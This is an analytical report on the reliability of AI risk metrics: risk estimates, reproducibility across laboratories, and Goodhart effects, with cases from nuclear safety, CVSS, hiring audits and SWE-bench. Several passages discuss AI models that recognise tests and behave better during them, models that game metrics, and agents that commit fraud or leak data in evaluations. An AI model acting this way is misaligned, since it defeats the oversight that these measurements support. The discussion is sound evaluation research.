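For common harms, the obvious way to check an estimate is to wait and count the harms that occur. The invented model predicts 24 successful attacks a year with AI and 10 without. If the records were complete, one year of data would usually be enough to tell which rate was right, because if the true average were 10, a year with 24 or more attacks would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 years.

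Real records are incomplete. If victims report only about 40% of attacks, 24 attacks leave about 10 reports, which is what an analyst who assumed full reporting would expect without AI. Jackson and colleagues list further problems. Sources differ widely in their estimates of damage, and databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether the attacker used AI. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, data on attacks without it will become scarce, so the baseline will be harder to update. AI models and attackers' habits are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular model.

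Large effects should still be visible. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial increase in one type of ransomware attack once AI models solve all the tasks in the BountyBench benchmark. SaferAI expects companies that monitor cyberattacks to be able to notice an increase that size. If AI models solve all the tasks and the attacks don't increase, the estimates need revising.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is an unacceptable way to check an estimate of its probability, and it also provides almost no useful evidence. Suppose one estimate of the annual probability is 1 in 100 and another is 1 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the first is correct and 99.9% if the second is. Ten such years would therefore favour the second estimate by a factor of only about 1.1, although the two differ by a factor of 100. As with failure-free tests, the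 absence of disasters sets an upper limit on the risk, but a very loose one.

#### Testing one link at a time

The most promising check for catastrophic risks is probably a controlled trial of a single stage. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI model, then compare the two groups' success rates. If experts predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 25% to 70%, but people using AI succeed only 35% of the time in the trial, the researchers can correct the estimate for that stage before they calculate the total. SaferAI plans to publish such predictions before trials take place, so that it can't adjust them afterwards.

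A trial could also have settled much of the disagreement between the two groups in the Cybench pilot. But trials don't measure how many people want to cause a catastrophe, and volunteers doing a safe version of a task may behave differently from determined criminals. Trials are also slow compared with AI development, so the tested model may be out of date by the time results appear.

Sensitivity analysis takes much less work. The analyst changes one input at a time and records how the result changes. In the invented example, varying the success rate from 2% to 20% raises the expected damage from $12 million to $120 million, while varying the number of groups from 40 to 60 raises it only from $38 million to $58 million. More research on the success rate is therefore more useful than a better count of criminal groups. The analysis doesn't test whether either range is right, and it can't reveal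 a scenario the analyst left out.

Omitted scenarios are a particular problem for thresholds. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods may in effect give a lower limit on risk, because they add up only the scenarios they model. A company can use a lower limit to show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

### The lesson of the Reactor Safety Study

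Nuclear engineers faced these problems in the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was, according to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as a loss of cooling, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault through the safety systems that might or might not stop it. The engineers had failure records for many pumps and valves, so they could combine the probabilities of these smaller failures to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened.

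The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked the figure, and the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group endorsed the method and wanted the Commission to use it more widely. But it could not determine whether the study's absolute probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought their error ranges were "greatly understated". In January 1979 the Commission stated that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

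Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied only about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown in that time. One accident can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but it is a reason to doubt it. The study was better at comparing sources of risk. Regulators at the time concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor disturbance, after which a valve stuck open and operators made things worse by misreading the situation.

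Relative results are often more trustworthy than absolute ones because some errors cancel out. In the invented example, expected damage falls to $24 million if the police halve the number of attempts, and to $36 million if companies improve their defences and cut the success rate from 8% to 6%. If each attack really costs $10 million instead of $2 million, the figures become $120 million and $180 million. The original estimates were wrong by a factor of five, but halving the attempts is still the better choice. Jackson and colleagues regard it as a good sign when models that disagree about total damage rank the same measures in the same order.

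Errors cancel only if they affect both options equally. If criminals who make fewer attempts choose easier targets, and their success rate rises to 20%, the damage after the police action is $60 million and the ranking reverses. AI modellers also lack an equivalent of the valve failure records that nuclear engineers had, and the attackers in their models adapt. So the precedent supports cautious use of AI risk models to compare safeguards, but gives little support to a rule such as "deploy if the annual probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000".

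### Anthropic's "low" rating

AI developers can also rate catastrophic risks in words, but this has much the same weaknesses as a risk matrix. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal security blog. Anthropic's argument consists of claims such as that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, or that certain harms are "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

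Researchers at METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

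Two people can therefore accept the same rating but expect very different things from the next model. The figures below are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR has endorsed them.

| | Someone who trusts the training and safeguards | Someone who trusts only the limited capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerously misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that it could then cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
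| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 10% | 50% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall chance if a later model's capability figure is 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

Both people would call the current risk "low" and write "0.1%", so a single number would have hidden their disagreement just as the word did. Readers who saw the separate factors could have spotted it, possibly on the day Anthropic published its report instead of two months later. They could also have seen that the second person's estimate rises fiftyfold as soon as the models become capable enough.

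Numbers for each claim would also show how Anthropic combines its evidence. It gives four lines of evidence against unnoticed misalignment that is severe and pervasive. It says each line alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes overall that it is "very unlikely". Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each line alone would reduce the probability to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the four lines are independent, together they reduce the odds to 1 to 256, or about 0.4%. If all four would miss the same kind of deception, the probability stays at 20%. Readers can't tell from the words alone how much the conclusion depends on independence.

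Still, numbers would not have revealed evidence that Anthropic left out of the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal report, and examples in it made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who used the public version to estimate the chance that safeguards fail would probably have been too optimistic, even with careful arithmetic.

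METR has also found problems with verbal ratings without replacing them with numbers. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research. In November, METR reviewed the same topic in Anthropic's August report, with access to extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a framework asked developers for a range on each factor, reviewers could locate such disagreements more easily, but they would still need the underlying evidence to resolve them.

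## Whether organisations using the same metric get the same answer

METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's own evidence, but banks that report the same metric each collect their own. A difference between the banks' results might therefore come from their chatbots or from their testing methods. A metric is reproducible if different organisations get the same value when they measure the same system.

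Suppose a profile names one metric for bank chatbots, the rate of harmful advice, and two banks buy the same chatbot. Their reports could still diverge in five ways:

- One bank decides that the metric does not apply, because it calls its chatbot a search tool.
- One bank tests the chatbot with access to the current fee tables and the other tests it without them.
- One bank's reviewers count a misleading answer as harmful and the other's do not.
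- One bank publishes its only result and the other publishes the best of three.
- Both banks report 3%, but one has a limit of 2% and the other a limit of 5%.

NIST could write a perfectly precise formula for the metric and still prevent none of these.

### Separating chance from differences between laboratories

Suppose five laboratories test one chatbot and report failure rates of 2.0, 2.4, 3.1, 4.0 and 3.5%. The mean is 3.0%. If the limit is 3%, the chatbot passes at two laboratories and fails at the other three.

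These figures alone don't show why the laboratories disagree. Each may have drawn different questions, in which case some of the variation is chance. They may also differ systematically, for example because one has stricter reviewers. In an inter-laboratory study, every laboratory repeats the whole test several times so that statisticians can separate the two causes. If s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, and s_L is the standard deviation between the laboratories' long-run averages, then a single result from a randomly chosen laboratory has the variance

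s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

If each laboratory reports the average of n runs, variation between runs adds only s_r²/n to the variance of the reported figures, but differences between laboratories still add s_L².

The five figures have a variance of 0.655, in squared percentage points. Suppose each is the average of four runs, and runs within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Chance then accounts for 0.4²/4 = 0.04 of the variance, which leaves 0.615 for differences between laboratories. Asking more questions would barely help, so the laboratories should compare their methods instead. But if runs within a laboratory had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, chance would account for 0.64, nearly all of the variance, and asking more questions would remove most of the disagreement.

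In the first case, a single run at a random laboratory has a variance of 0.615 + 0.16 = 0.775, or a standard deviation of 0.88 points. If results are normally distributed, the chatbot's average rate must be about 1.55% for 95% of such runs to fall below the 3% limit. The developer could reduce the rate to that level, which is about half the limit, or it could find out which laboratory reports 2.0% and have the chatbot tested there.

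Five laboratories are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. The standard deviation of their figures is 0.81 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.3.

### Differences in test set-up

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes these results from ARC Prize, which organises the test. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. A buyer who saw only the 100% and the 79% would rank Astra above Fable, even though Fable scored higher when both used the standard set-up.

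Neither of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores is a mistake. The standard set-up is probably fairer for comparing models, while the adapted one better shows what this model can do with good support. The higher score may be more relevant for a test of dangerous capabilities, because criminals can adapt their set-up too.

National AI safety institutes have studied such differences by testing the same model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first attempt, in which the Singaporean, British and American institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the United States used the same eight. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American test, so its error rate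 was nearly three times as high in the first as in the last. The British and American margins of error were only about half a percentage point.

The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. After they fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the largest gap between institutes fell from 6.5 points to 1.6. They looked for a bug because their results differed, so this method would not have found an error that all three shared.

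Their results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, were harder to reconcile. The F1 scores were 73.3% for the United Kingdom, 77.5% for Singapore and 82.7% for the United States. The American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. Since all of these are reasonable ways to run SQuAD2.0, a profile that named only the benchmark would allow scores to differ by more than nine points depending on the method chosen. The institutes found it useful to report the range of scores across different prompts, and a profile could also specify that this range be reported.

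For the third joint exercise, the institutes agreed more of the set-up in advance. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British, European and Australian teams ran two hacking benchmarks with a common baseline: ten attempts at each task and the same randomness setting, text limit and tools. They then varied one setting at a time. Most of the changes made little difference. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect on the success rate, and more randomness clearly lowered it for only one of the two models. A protocol may therefore not have to fix every detail, but finding out which details matter requires this kind of experiment.

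Scores also depend on how a laboratory counts repeated attempts. One model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark on some attempts but not on others. A laboratory that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds would give the model full marks for all 45, while one that averages the attempts would give it only partial marks for them.

Commercial testers have less opportunity to find such differences. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that ten testers in a Singaporean pilot used their own proprietary platforms to test AI applications. If two of them got different results, they might be unwilling to share the code that would explain why.

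### Differences in scoring

The third joint exercise also tested whether AI agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human annotators and two AI judges marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, for instance when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. A laboratory using either judge would therefore usually report a safer agent than a laboratory using human annotators on the same transcripts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that human reviewers also found errors in automated scoring in the network's second exercise.

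The human annotators were also an imperfect standard, because they disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some annotators marked unclear cases as a pass or a fail, while others marked them "not applicable". Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and leaves 10 unclear. Its pass rate is 60% if the laboratory counts all the tasks and 67% if it excludes the unclear ones. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the criteria for ambiguous tasks before marking starts.

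Security analysts have dealt with this problem for much longer. They rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attack requires the victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Two analysts can therefore get different scores only if they answer at least one question differently.

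Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw. One question concerns "scope", roughly whether an attack can affect components beyond the one that contains the flaw. Users split about 60% to 40% on this question for each of the five flaws where the researchers studied it. Agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

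Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity category. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed category. Some of the disagreement between analysts therefore arises because each analyst's own scores vary over time, and a company that always asked the same person would still get inconsistent scores. The researchers chose questions and flaws that experts had found difficult, so these results probably overstate the disagreement in everyday scoring.

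Everyday scores still differ a lot. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores in the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, with those that software companies and other authorised organisations gave to the same flaws. The scores conflicted for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 flaws scored by both. The database's staff do not score every flaw, and when they leave one unscored, they may be accepting the other organisation's score. If they agreed with the other score in all of those cases, the share in conflict would be about 37%.

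Some of these conflicts are legitimate. One organisation may distribute software with a security feature switched on by default, which makes a flaw harder to exploit in its version than in the original. Both scores can then be right because they describe different products. Two banks that use the same AI model with different safeguards could disagree for the same reason, and requiring them to report the same number would hide a real difference.

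### New York's hiring-audit law

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a useful test case because it names a metric, though it sets no pass mark. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools have had to publish a summary of a yearly independent audit. The metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

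*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audits and 13 had published notices to applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its output more weight than any other criterion. Employers judge this for themselves, so an outsider can't tell whether the 373 without a published audit broke the law or had no tool that it covers.

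Auditors also had wide freedom to choose the data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports. About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, which auditors may pool from several employers, and 16% used test data. In some of the test data, applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so even a correct calculation would not show how the tool treats applicants.

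Auditors interpreted the formula's comparison group differently, partly because the law lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A group's rate can't exceed that of the most selected group, so no impact ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that was. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A, 40% of group B, and 60% of group C, which has only 10 of the 1,000 applicants. If the auditor compares everyone with group C, the ratio for group B is 0.67 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If the auditor compares everyone with group A, the ratio for group B is 0.8, which meets the rule, and the ratio for group C is 1.2.

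For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often use a different cut-off. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43. Even if every auditor calculated 0.92, readers could infer little from that figure about who gets an interview.

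Missing data added more uncertainty, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the employer that selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women had another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%), depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

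Published results may also look better than unpublished ones. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that researchers suspect employers of posting favourable audits and withholding those that show bias, because a bad audit could help someone sue them. Not all published audits were favourable, however, as 53% of those in Gerchick and colleagues' collection included at least one ratio below 0.8. Each employer could decide what to do about a low ratio.

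Officials who checked the audits also disagreed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, which the law firm DLA Piper summarises in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. The city officials had not used the city's formal workbook for such reviews.

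This law is weak evidence against naming metrics, because it named one but left its rules on almost everything else vague. A more careful law could have specified the comparison group, banned invented scores and required the cut-off that employers use. But a short entry in a NIST profile could easily have the same gaps.

### Banks that rated the same loans

Conditions for a shared metric are better in bank regulation, because the rules are detailed and supervisors check the results. The metric is the capital ratio, a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Large banks can use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan, so two banks with the same loans and the same capital can report different ratios.

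The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together bank supervisors from around the world, has measured how much this matters. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) asked 32 large international banks to assess the same set of governments, banks and companies as borrowers. If the differences between their assessments held for all of a bank's lending to these types of borrower, a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10% could report anything from about 8% to 12%, depending on its models. For a bank with $10 million of capital, those ratios would correspond to risk-weighted assets of $125 million and $83 million. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would stay within one percentage point of 10%.

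The banks mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was, particularly for governments, which default so rarely that banks have little data on them. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the relative results seem more dependable than the absolute ones, and the same may be true when evaluators compare AI models.

The Committee also estimated from the exercise that up to three-quarters of the wide variation in risk weights between banks came from real differences in what the banks owned. This tempered critics' suspicion that the banks' methods were partly to blame. Nobody can separate these two causes using published ratios alone, because doing so requires several organisations to measure the same thing.

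### Consistency without a named metric

These failures don't show that organisations would be more consistent if they chose their own metrics. AI companies have mostly had that freedom when writing their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

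The grades measure how much the companies commit to on paper, so they don't show how far two companies' test results would differ. The vague thresholds are more relevant to that question, because vague wording can hide disagreement, as the word "low" did in Anthropic's risk report. Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors', so they could all become less safe while each still meets its own standard.

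A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerances and thresholds. The companies could therefore copy much of what they need on governance from one another, but someone would still have to develop better thresholds.

Independent auditors, who companies agreed to hire under the White House accord, might not make the results more consistent. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments that have "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". One might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards under review, or agree a scope that leaves out the main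 risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, makes a similar case, arguing that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors' firms sell audits, and established firms tend to gain from rules that new competitors struggle to meet. Their warnings are also predictions, since the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. But New York's experience makes the warnings plausible, because its auditors had to be independent and had a named metric, yet still disagreed about how to calculate it.

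### What has made results more consistent

Sharing code and logs produced the largest measured improvement, cutting the gap between the three institutes' results on the maths test by about three-quarters. It also took little extra work, since the institutes had already run the tests. A company that wants to keep its test questions secret could still let another laboratory inspect its scoring code.

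Written guidance seems to help if people read it. In the CVSS survey, users who consulted the official documents while scoring did about 0.4 standard deviations better, although careful people may be more likely to consult them. About 30% of respondents had never read them. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Wunder and colleagues note that the guidance on difficult cases is spread over three documents, and suggest building more of it into the online calculator that most users already have open.

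More detailed descriptions also help. Microsoft sometimes publishes several flaws with identical descriptions, and it had given different ratings within 207 of 291 such groups (71%). When Zhang and colleagues compared only flaws that also matched in the affected product and type of weakness, the ratings differed in 75 of 159 groups (47%), so some of the apparent inconsistency came from details that the descriptions left out. They also found that disagreement between organisations had decreased since 2025, as the industry changed how it reports flaws. The group that maintains CVSS is now adding explanations of scoring differences to its published guidance.

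Laboratories could also test a reference system alongside the new one. Suppose many laboratories have established that a particular chatbot has a failure rate of 3.0%. If one laboratory measures 2.0% for a new chatbot and only 2.1% for this reference, its method is probably too lenient, and the new chatbot's failure rate is probably close to 3%. The reference must not change, so a model with downloadable weights is a better choice than an online service that its developer can update. The reference also has to fail in similar ways to the new system, or the correction will be wrong.

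The evidence for accrediting testers is weaker. Attending an official CVSS course had no detectable effect on scores, but so few of the 196 users had taken one that the survey could easily have missed a benefit. Accreditation would probably improve consistency more if it depended on performance rather than attendance. An accreditor could ask every applicant to label the same 200 chatbot answers, for which experts had already agreed labels, and reject applicants who miss too many of the harmful ones. It could repeat the test every year with new answers, since the CVSS users' judgements changed within nine months.

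To find out how much naming a metric increases agreement, NIST could give the same three chatbots to 40 organisations. Half would choose their own metrics and limits, and half would use a metric, protocol and limit from a draft profile. NIST could then compare how often the organisations in each half agreed on which chatbots were safe enough to use. One of the chatbots should have a serious fault that the draft metric does not cover, because the organisations using the profile might all approve it.

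## What happens when a metric becomes a target or a legal duty

A shared metric that works well in a trial may work badly once contracts, bonuses or lawsuits depend on it, because people then have a reason to improve the number by any means available. The bank that counts requests for a human could cut them from 14 a day to 5 by moving the "speak to a person" button to the bottom of a menu, which would make the metric look much better but leave customers worse off.

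### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. People now call this Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, lists them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a metric correlates imperfectly with the goal, because the system with the best score usually owes part of that score to luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot on 1,000 questions each, and every version has a true error rate of 3%. The standard deviation of one result is √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.54 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations below 3%, or roughly 2%. If the developer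 releases that version and advertises a 2% error rate, the rate for customers will still be 3%. *Embedded Agency* describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, and here the developer can correct the estimate just by retesting the chosen version on new questions.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the metric and the goal were correlated. A coding benchmark might measure skill well while AI models solve between 30% and 70% of its problems. But if many of the remaining problems are faulty, a model that solves 98% has probably done something other than write better code. This failure is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in results from weaker models.

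Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric and a goal are correlated, but the metric doesn't cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an AI model that scores answers may learn to give long ones higher scores. A developer who trains a chatbot to raise those scores then gets longer answers that are no better.

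The hidden button is a case of adversarial Goodhart, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines as adversaries trying to game the chosen metric. Custis of the Partnership on AI warned NIST about this kind of gaming. The adversary can be the AI model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it studied as too weak to manipulate a metric on purpose, but says it is entirely plausible that later ones could.

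El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from over-optimising a metric depends on the tail of the gap between metric and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimising is merely useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. Suppose one chatbot version in 1,000 gives terrible advice but gets a perfect score. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 10 versions, there is a 1% chance that one of them is like this. With 1,000 versions, the chance is 63%. Testing more versions would normally help the developer find a better chatbot, but here it mostly raises the chance of releasing one that gives terrible advice.

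Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the four mechanisms are only candidate explanations for problems in AI evaluation, and that a symptom alone doesn't identify which one is the cause. The right remedy depends on the mechanism. For example, testing with new questions would expose a score that was high by luck, but it wouldn't fix the problem of a hidden button.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

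SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts screened 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark for faults. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of announcements of new models.

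In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
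- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These were unusually hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, well above the research group Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, given on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that wrote perfect code but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required would score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

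The second problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen test material in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

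Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 80% is too high or too low. The two also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the test expects. OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, though it didn't estimate how many points each model gained from it.

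This could happen without anyone cheating, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training. That is more worrying for a framework, since honest organisations would have had the same trouble. If NIST had named SWE-bench Verified in a profile when the benchmark came out, the profile would have needed a replacement within 18 months.

### Models that recognise a test

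A metric can also lose meaning if an AI model can tell that it is being tested. In October 2025, Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November 2026, highlighted that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra had, a finding Mowshowitz (2026) repeats in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

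A model may or may not behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, the metric can improve while behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it recognises as tests and 1% of all others. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%. If the next version recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to about 0.15%. The developer would report that it had nearly halved misbehaviour, although users would see no difference.

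OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and should be interpreted alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A threshold in a framework would need a similar qualification. For the most capable models, a very low rate of misbehaviour in an artificial test is weaker evidence than it was a few years ago. Tests built from real conversations, such as OpenAI's simulation of deployment, are probably less affected.

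### Remedies and their costs

**Private questions** are the most direct protection against contamination. OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers filter the tests out of training data. It also wants experts to write more tests privately, though it admits this takes a lot of resources. Another drawback is that outsiders can't check private questions for faults. Finding the faults in SWE-bench Verified took several large rounds of human review, and the same faults might go unnoticed for longer in a secret benchmark.

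**Rotation** means replacing questions regularly. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, it was concerned that the model might already have seen older software flaws, so it built an additional test from flaws of the previous three months. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a change in the error rate may not reflect a change in the model. Suppose a bank's chatbot got 3% of last quarter's questions wrong and an updated version gets 4% of this quarter's wrong. If the old version gets 4.5% of this quarter's questions wrong, the update was an improvement.

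That requires the old version to be available and someone to pay for the extra run. Epoch AI faced a similar cost in February 2026, when scores rose significantly after it upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified. It re-tested key models and now leaves all the earlier results out of its default graph.

**Using several metrics at once** makes gaming harder if improving one number dishonestly tends to worsen another. A bank that hides the button for requesting a human will get fewer requests but probably more complaints and repeated questions. However, adding metrics also produces more false alarms. A safe chatbot with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent metrics has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The bank could loosen every limit to compensate, but then each metric would catch fewer real problems.

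Expiry dates prevent a framework from recommending a benchmark that no longer works. But age is only a crude guide to when that happens. In the analysis of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, as were 42.9% of those less than two years old. A benchmark should therefore expire before its set date if an audit finds too many faulty questions, if models can recite the test, or if the leading systems' scores are too close to distinguish. Someone also has to have a replacement ready. OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had some contamination too, although OpenAI found it was rarer and less severe.

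Outside testers make it harder for a company to tune its system to the test or publish only its best result. But they cost money and need access to confidential systems, and New York's hiring audits showed that independent auditors can still calculate the same metric in different ways.

### What a voluntary framework can require

A voluntary framework can't require any of this, but NIST could say what an organisation has to do before it claims to follow the framework. A customer could then check the claim. The remedies differ in how much NIST could do on its own.

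| Remedy | What NIST could write | What would depend on others |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Advice on keeping questions secret | An institution to hold the questions and run the tests |
| Rotation | A maximum age for test questions | Money and experts for new questions |
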